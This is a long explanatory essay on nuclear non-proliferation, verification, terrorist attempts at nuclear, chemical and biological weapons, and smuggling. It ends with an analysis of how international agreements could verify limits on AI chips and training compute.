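The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easiest for the superpowers to accept, because it let them keep their weapons and meant fewer other governments could start a nuclear war or ignore their advice. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to prevent West Germany from getting the bomb. Talks moved faster once the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. The final wording let the United States keep bombs on its allies' territory as long as they stayed under American control.

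Much of the benefit for countries without the bomb came from each other's promises not to build it. Sweden had less need for nuclear weapons if Germany had none. Countries without the bomb also got access to civilian technology, and many got protection. American allies in Europe and Asia could rely on American nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union restrained its allies from seeking their own. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional because a country that wanted the protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions.

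The United States also put pressure on its allies. In the mid-1970s it pushed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plutonium plant, warning that the purchase would put the two countries' security and nuclear ties at risk, and South Korea cancelled it. Poorer countries with no alliance and no nuclear industry gave up less by signing the treaty, because they could not have built a bomb soon anyway.

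A written assurance protects a state less reliably than an alliance does. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for economic help and a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had independent control of the warheads and may not have been able to keep a working deterrent, but other governments have almost certainly noticed that the promise did not protect it.

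### Does the treaty freeze an unequal order?

India refused to sign, and its foreign minister later called the system "nuclear apartheid". The charge is that the treaty permanently divides countries by when they first tested a bomb. China, which tested in 1964, is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, while India, which tested in 1974, could join only by disarming. Members without the bomb gave up leverage in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely without getting a disarmament deadline.

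The treaty's defenders reply that it gives nobody a right to keep nuclear weapons for ever. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must complete disarmament negotiations as well as begin them. Arsenals have also shrunk: Robichaud puts the two superpowers' combined total at 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended, and each now has a little over 5,000. A country that left the treaty in protest would not make the five nuclear states it recognises disarm, and would give its own neighbours a new reason to want a bomb.

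The defence explains why so many governments stay in a treaty they consider unfair, but it does not show that the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their side of the bargain. In 2026 the first draft of the Review Conference's outcome document included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Negotiators later removed this language, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

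### North Korea leaves

The NPT sets no penalty for breaking it. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, and the Council decides what to do, subject to the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. The inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and asked to see two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

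The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

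The treaty's members have never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 members still includes it. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, but this provides no way to recover North Korea's plutonium.

The episode suggests that Baruch's case against the veto was a little stronger than his critics allowed. They were right that no voting rule could make a great power submit to punishment. But the veto also protects smaller countries that a great power does not want punished, and a united Council might have acted sooner against them. It might still have failed, because North Korea could threaten Seoul with conventional artillery.

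### How the superpowers checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their own weapons limits and checked each other's compliance, rather than submitting their weapons to the IAEA. They added methods of checking as trust and need grew.

**Satellites** came first. Under the agreements of 1972, each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines from space, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide things from them. This worked for big objects that take years to build, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

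**Data exchange** gave each side declarations to check. The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other how many missiles and bombers they had, where they kept them, and when any of this changed. Each also had to share the radio data from its missile tests, which helped the other work out what the missiles could carry.

Large-scale **on-site inspection** began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. Each could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The American factory, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules, and Soviet inspectors spent years checking what left it.

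New START, signed in 2010, combined all three. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In a typical inspection of a missile base:

1. The inspectors arrived in the country and then named the base they wanted to see.
2. The hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
3. The inspectors picked one missile.
4. The hosts opened its front section, with covers over the warheads to protect their design, and the inspectors counted.

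Spot checks like this can deter cheating even though inspectors don't look at everything. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, one random check would have a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten independent checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. The chance of detection is lower if the cheating is rarer, and the method did not cover warheads in storage, which no American-Russian treaty ever limited.

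Verification could not save the INF Treaty once relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Inspections had ended in 2001, as planned. When the United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, it had to rely on intelligence that it would not fully publish. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

### New START expires

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had suspended inspections under the treaty in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits.

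The expiry left the two countries with no agreed limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. By August no talks were taking place, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

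China has little reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. An equal limit would either let China build up or require the other two to make enormous cuts.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

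### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members are supposed to review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document by consensus. They last adopted one in 2010. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the first time three conferences in a row have failed.

The immediate obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT review conference was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision.

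Each of the two previous conferences had also failed over a single regional dispute. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

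That advice may underrate the other disagreements. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thought members had come remarkably close to agreement, but Viet told reporters, in remarks published by the UN, that it would be inaccurate to say they had agreed on all but one paragraph. They got that far partly by removing difficult material, and the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific disarmament commitments. The last draft did not call for a successor to New START, and it no longer mentioned North Korea, apparently because Russia objected.

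Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that the failure changes nobody's legal duties, but she also told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless. An American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three subjects of the original bargain. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

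## How well the restrictions have worked

As far as anyone knows, no private person or group has built a nuclear weapon. A few have tried to use biological or chemical weapons, and the best-known attempts killed fewer than thirty people in total. The restrictions are only part of the reason, because some attackers were incompetent, some were unlucky, and most violent groups seem never to have tried.

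### Four attempts

| | Resources | Harm from these weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A commune of several thousand people with its own medical laboratory | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | About 10,000 members in Japan, some trained scientists, millions of dollars | Nerve agent killed about 20 people and injured thousands; no known casualties from germs |
| Al-Qaeda, 1990s–2001 | Money, a refuge in Afghanistan, a few trained scientists | None |
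| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | Five deaths, 17 people ill |

The Rajneeshees followed an Indian guru who had settled in Oregon. Some of them planned to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote, and they tested the plan in local restaurants with a microbe that causes food poisoning. The law did not stop them from having the microbe, because their medical laboratory had a lawful reason to keep it. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The attack was discovered a year later, when the guru fell out with senior followers and publicly accused them, and two of them went to prison. The group's limited aims did more to limit the harm than anything the government did, because the microbe it chose rarely kills.

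Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill on a large scale. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and decided to hasten it after the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 election. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. Much of the evidence comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, whose team interviewed former leaders of the cult, including some on death row.

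The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax between 1990 and 1993. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. It had avoided culture collections, presumably because it feared police could trace an order, and the anthrax it eventually obtained was a vaccine strain. Bleek thinks other obstacles would probably have defeated the cult anyway. The head of the programme had studied virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria.

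Japanese police missed several chances to discover Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

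The cult had more success with chemical weapons. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can rely much more on written instructions (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13. They had rushed that batch because they expected a police raid, and its poor quality probably saved many lives. Japan did not pass a law specifically against making sarin until April 1995.

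Asahara decided that American warnings about germ weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Similar warnings made al-Qaeda interested in the weapons. In a 1999 memo that The Wall Street Journal found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

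A former member of al-Qaeda told a New York court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993. The seller was probably a swindler. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, but there is no sign that he got a weapon design or fissile material from them. Al-Qaeda also recruited people with scientific training to work on anthrax in Afghanistan. The recruits apparently still had no dangerous strain when the American invasion ended the project. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the biological programme had been further along than American intelligence had believed before the war. The United States invaded because of the hijackings of 11 September 2001, so the laboratory work stopped when it did partly by luck.

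In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax went to American news organisations and two senators. The Justice Department and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, had acted alone. Their inquiry spanned six continents and included 9,100 interviews, according to Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. In a reply listed among the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*, the FBI said that the case had never rested on science alone.

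No control stopped the 2001 anthrax letters. Some told the reader to take penicillin, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

These cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Danzig's team compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded (CNAS 2011).

### What smugglers have offered for sale

Between 1993 and the end of 2025, the IAEA recorded 4,626 incidents in its database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. Nuclear Engineering International breaks these incidents down by intent.

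| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), and that category includes natural uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without enrichment. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains that thieves may want the devices containing these sources for their resale or scrap value.

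Few of the recorded incidents involved weapons-usable material. Of the 290 trafficking incidents up to 2019, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium (Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*). Together these were about 5% of trafficking incidents and 0.4% of all incidents in the IAEA database at the time. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have been of a few grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994.

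The database mostly records failed smuggling attempts. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded, and governments report only what they choose to. In 2025, only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything.

The most serious thefts followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, counted at least seven clear cases of weapons-usable material going missing between 1992 and 1994. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow, who had no buyer, took home 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over five months. Police found the uranium only after arresting him on suspicion of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

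Officials are particularly worried by three small seizures of uranium, in Bulgaria in 1999, France in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. American and French scientists found that the uranium in all three came from a single stockpile, probably produced at the Mayak plant in Russia (Center for Public Integrity, 2015), and someone may still have the rest of it.

People are still trying to sell such material. In March 2026 a New York judge sentenced Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese national, to 20 years in prison for trafficking nuclear material, drugs and weapons. Ebisawa had offered uranium, and later plutonium, to a man he believed was an Iranian general, in exchange for missiles and other weapons for an insurgent group in Myanmar. The man was working with an undercover agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 2022 one of Ebisawa's partners showed the agent samples in Thailand, and Thai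 authorities helped seize them. An American laboratory found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in the samples, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026).

The case was further from a bomb than the term "weapons-grade" suggests. The term describes the plutonium's mix of isotopes (different forms of the element), and the laboratory said only that the amount was detectable. According to The Journal, the Justice Department acknowledged that the plutonium would suit a weapon only "if produced in sufficient quantities". One of Ebisawa's partners also claimed to have more than 100 kg of uranium, but in a form similar to the concentrate that mines produce. The sting caught a willing seller, but it provides little evidence about real demand because the buyer was a government agent.

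### Forecasts and the nine nuclear-armed states

The number of nuclear-armed states has grown much more slowly than experts expected in the 1960s. That number affects private groups too, because each new arsenal is another place from which someone could steal a weapon or its material.

Four states had the bomb in 1963, when President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 could have it. According to Asterisk, his warning drew on a secret study by Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, which named eight more states that might acquire the bomb by 1973.

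| McNamara's candidates | What happened |
|---|---|
| China, Israel | Had the bomb by 1973 |
| India | Tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never built one |

Two of the countries McNamara listed built the bomb within the period he predicted, and two more built it later. Pakistan and North Korea, which he did not list, also built it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were the first four, and China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. The nine had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*.

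Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, so the low count does not prove that he misjudged it. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) lists 13 that began working towards a bomb and then stopped, including Argentina, Brazil, Sweden and Taiwan. Alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack all discouraged them. According to Asterisk, an international norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

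### Did the treaty itself matter?

The NPT's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened after 1968. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The main difficulty in judging the NPT's effect is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in the bomb and sign, while ten want it and stay out, and five of those ten build one. Half the non-members would have the bomb and none of the members would, even though the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour. Sceptics think this is largely true of the NPT, and that membership results from restraint rather than causing it.

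Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from other differences between members and non-members. For each country in each year, they used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, then compared members with similar non-members. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14% chance inside it, a reduction of about five-sixths.

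Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, though. Governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so two countries may look alike in the data when only one has secretly decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Weapons programmes are also rare and secret, and changing the dates of a few can change a study's result.

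Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged states from starting a programme but made those that already had one less likely to give it up. This could be another selection effect, because a government that starts a programme despite the treaty is probably unusually determined.

No state has produced a nuclear weapon while under the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and North Korea left three years before its first test. Iraq, however, came close to producing one while still a member. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, but the five-sixths figure is best read as an upper estimate, because the most likely hidden bias is that countries less interested in the bomb were more willing to join.

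None of these studies measures the treaty's effect on private groups. The treaty could hinder those groups only indirectly, by limiting how many countries have material worth stealing.

### Why there is no private nuclear weapon

There are four common explanations for the absence of private nuclear weapons, and they predict different things about the cases above.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
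|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Groups get stuck at fissile material but get further with chemicals and germs | Al-Qaeda's uranium purchase; Aum's sarin | Aum's failure with germs |
| Difficulty | Rich amateurs fail and trained specialists succeed | Aum's germs; the anthrax letters | Aum's sarin, in part |
| Lack of motive | Few groups try, even when the rules are weak | The Luch thief, who had no buyer | Aum; al-Qaeda |
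| Law | Groups change their plans to avoid the police, and attempts rise when controls weaken | Aum's fear of a traceable order; the post-Soviet thefts | The Rajneeshees; the anthrax letters |

Scarce material is the best explanation for why no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The Nth Country Experiment suggested that a few good physicists could produce a workable design, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to have been the main barrier. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and wanted a nuclear weapon badly enough to buy land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Even if it had found some, it would have needed an enrichment plant.

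But plutonium is scarce only for private buyers. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the world's separated stock at 570 tonnes, about 71,000 times the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Private groups cannot get it because governments own most of it and guard it, so the law is part of the reason for the scarcity.

The Soviet collapse is the closest thing to a test of these restrictions. Stealing uranium was still a crime in Russia in 1992, but accounting for nuclear material was poor, guards were demoralised and many nuclear workers had lost most of their income. Thefts soon followed, which suggests that guarding and tracking the material prevents more theft than the threat of prison does. Luck seems to have helped too, since the Luch engineer had no buyer for his uranium at about the time al-Qaeda had money to buy some but no genuine seller.

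The same reasoning makes Iran's missing uranium a problem for the ban on private weapons as well as for the NPT. In March 2026 President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize it, partly because officials feared Iran had moved it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). When a government hides material from inspectors and foreign bombers, it may also find that material harder to protect from its own staff.

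Private biological attacks are rare even though dangerous microbes have not been scarce. Larry Wayne Harris's order of plague bacteria in 1995 showed how loose American controls were, yet no wave of attacks followed. This suggests that difficulty or lack of motive has prevented attacks more than the law has. A state with tens of thousands of employees could overcome the difficulty, as Biopreparat showed, but Aum's failure suggests that a rich cult might not.

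It is hard to tell whether few groups have tried to get these weapons because they are difficult to make or because few groups want them, since a group that thinks a weapon is beyond it will look like one that does not want it. Asahara and al-Zawahiri heard much the same warnings and reached opposite conclusions about whether germ weapons were worth the effort. More groups might try if these weapons became easier to make, or if people merely came to believe they were, so the small number of past attempts is weak evidence about the future.

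### The person who already has access

Most of these barriers are meant to stop outsiders. If the FBI was right about Ivins, none of them applied to him. He had the anthrax, the equipment and decades of training, and the Army had provided or paid for all of it. He also helped the FBI analyse the letters early in the investigation.

The Luch engineer was an insider too, and so was Khan when he took centrifuge designs home from his job in the Netherlands. Insiders do not have to break in, and they know which checks their colleagues skip. Licensing does little to stop them, since their employer already has a licence.

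Employers and regulators therefore need different controls for insiders. They can require two people to be present whenever someone handles dangerous material, record who enters and when, and check stocks against inventory records. According to Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010), investigators found that Ivins had been alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends just before the likely posting dates, which had not been his habit. Someone reviewing the entry records that month might have asked him why, but it was years later that investigators used them to help build a case.

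Background checks are less reliable because dangerous insiders are rare. Suppose 10,000 people have access to dangerous microbes and one of them is planning an attack. A test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent people and could still miss the attacker. Employers would have to investigate all 100 without driving away honest staff or discouraging them from seeking psychiatric help.

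Insiders are easier to find after an attack because a limited number of people had access. The FBI could trace every scientist with access to Ivins's anthrax supply, though it still took years. The prospect of being caught may deter an insider who hopes to escape punishment, but not one who expects to die.

The United States responded to the letters by spending billions of dollars on biodefence research. The money paid for vaccines and treatments and gave many more people lawful access to dangerous microbes.

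## Controlling AI chips in the way fissile material is controlled

The scarcity of fissile material is the best explanation for why nobody has built a private nuclear weapon, so people who want to restrict AI have looked for an equally scarce ingredient. Most have settled on advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them.

### A narrow supply chain

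The most detailed proposal for controlling chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper contains a full draft treaty and describes the supply chain the treaty depends on. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can produce the kind that most AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. China has begun to build its own supply chain.

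Uranium mines and nuclear plants are more widespread than this, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which was written mainly under contract to OpenAI.

Chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and needs power lines that are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s.

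Chips are in one respect easier to account for than the plutonium in a bulk plant, because each chip is a separate item that can carry a serial number. Inspectors at a data centre with 100,000 chips could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

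Plutonium is radioactive, so inspectors can measure its radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. A chip emits heat but no radiation, and it looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering homework questions. Baker also sees no obvious AI equivalent of the environmental samples that can reveal uranium enrichment.

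Chips also have many more ordinary uses than fissile material. Governments have persuaded operators of research reactors to give up highly enriched uranium because the reactors can run on another fuel. They could not remove AI chips from the civilian economy in the same way, since most of the chips' customers are civilian.

Chips can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A register of chips therefore shows how fast their owner could train models, but not how many the owner has trained. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, so a smuggled stockpile of chips soon loses its value. Newer chips will be faster, though, so a smuggler will need fewer of them to replace the stockpile.

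The most important difference from fissile material is that people can copy a finished model. A chip register can help stop someone from training a model, but it offers little protection once the weights have leaked.

### What inspectors would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to check that owners are telling the truth about the computing they declare, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. They would do this in four steps.

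1. **Register the chips.** Owners report the type, number, location and serial numbers of their chips. Under MIRI's draft, governments would submit a first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip.
2. **Inspect the data centres.** Inspectors check a sample of chips against the register, look for undeclared rooms, and leave cameras behind.
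3. **Monitor power and network traffic.** Power use indicates how hard the chips are working. Chips that are training a model together exchange far more data than chips that are answering users' questions, so network traffic helps to tell the two apart.
4. **Check the declared work.** The operator keeps a log of what the chips did. Inspectors rerun some of the logged jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results.

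The third and fourth steps support what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

Checking what chips are used for is much harder than counting them. In training, an H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, so 10,000 of them perform about 3.5×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about 3% of that total. To rule out a single violation, inspectors would have to account for 97% of the data centre's work, or 99.7% if it had 100,000 chips. Inspectors of large plutonium plants have a similar problem.

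One way around the problem is to make the data centre physically unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a model together. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, however, even a single group would need monitoring, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about seven and a half months.

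### What exists and what has to be built

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, inspections and cameras | Where declared chips are | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | In use, but weak against small sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Almost any violation | Possible now, but nobody knows how reliably they would work |
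| Limits on network links | That separate groups of chips cannot train together | Close, using modified existing equipment |
| Power sensors and rerun jobs | Whether the declared work matches the total | Needs research and trusted data centres |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared work | Needs design and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it did | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

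The methods that are ready to use depend on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research, though on-site inspectors could often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

In a remote location check, servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. A quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server that sent the signal. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions of such features were two to five years away. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

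Baker's nuclear study supports cautious optimism. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, while weaker early systems missed secret programmes such as Iraq's. Baker argues that governments should develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up a limited system early, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

The record deserves some caution, because it would not include cheating that went undetected. Inspectors have also relied heavily on spies. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear sites in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after a war. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre would probably need help from intelligence agencies too, and the building would be harder to recognise than a nuclear site.

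### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft combines limits on training with a limit on how many chips anyone may keep unmonitored.

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that existed before the agreement |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training |
| Computing power of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

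These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous model, and they describe their numbers as guesses that governments should revise.

The limits on chips and on training fit together reasonably well. Sixteen H100s perform about 6.4×10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so they would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft's estimate is two years, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast, and slightly better use of the chips. Either way, few people would find it practical to break the main ban with an unmonitored set of chips. But such a set could reach 10²² operations in one to three weeks, so the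 rule on approval would depend largely on people's honesty.

Someone willing to hide more chips could finish much sooner. The number of chips needed is the total number of operations divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 290 | About $9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 29,000 | About $900 million |

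Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Chip controls would therefore be fairly reliable against a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but much less reliable against one of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins.

The nuclear equivalent of these limits is the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. That figure is based on the physics of the chain reaction, so someone with a tenth of the plutonium cannot build the same bomb by taking ten times as long. Chips are different because someone with half as many can train the same model in twice the time.

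People could also pool chips, as applicants for nuclear material could have done under the 1946 Act. Eighteen groups of 16 H100s, or 288 chips in total, could break the main ban in about 100 days if their owners could link them efficiently. The draft forbids linking them and bans research on training methods that would work across scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart regard such distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification, since a cheat who expected inspectors would have a reason to spread the work across many sites.

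### How progress erodes a fixed limit

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a fixed limit on computing would soon lose most of its effect.

| Years from now | H100s needed for 100 days to match a 10²⁶ model of today | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ model of today |
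|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 5 years |
| 1 | 9,600 | 20 months |
| 2 | 3,200 | 7 months |
| 3 | 1,100 | 2 months |
| 4 | 360 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 120 | 1 week |

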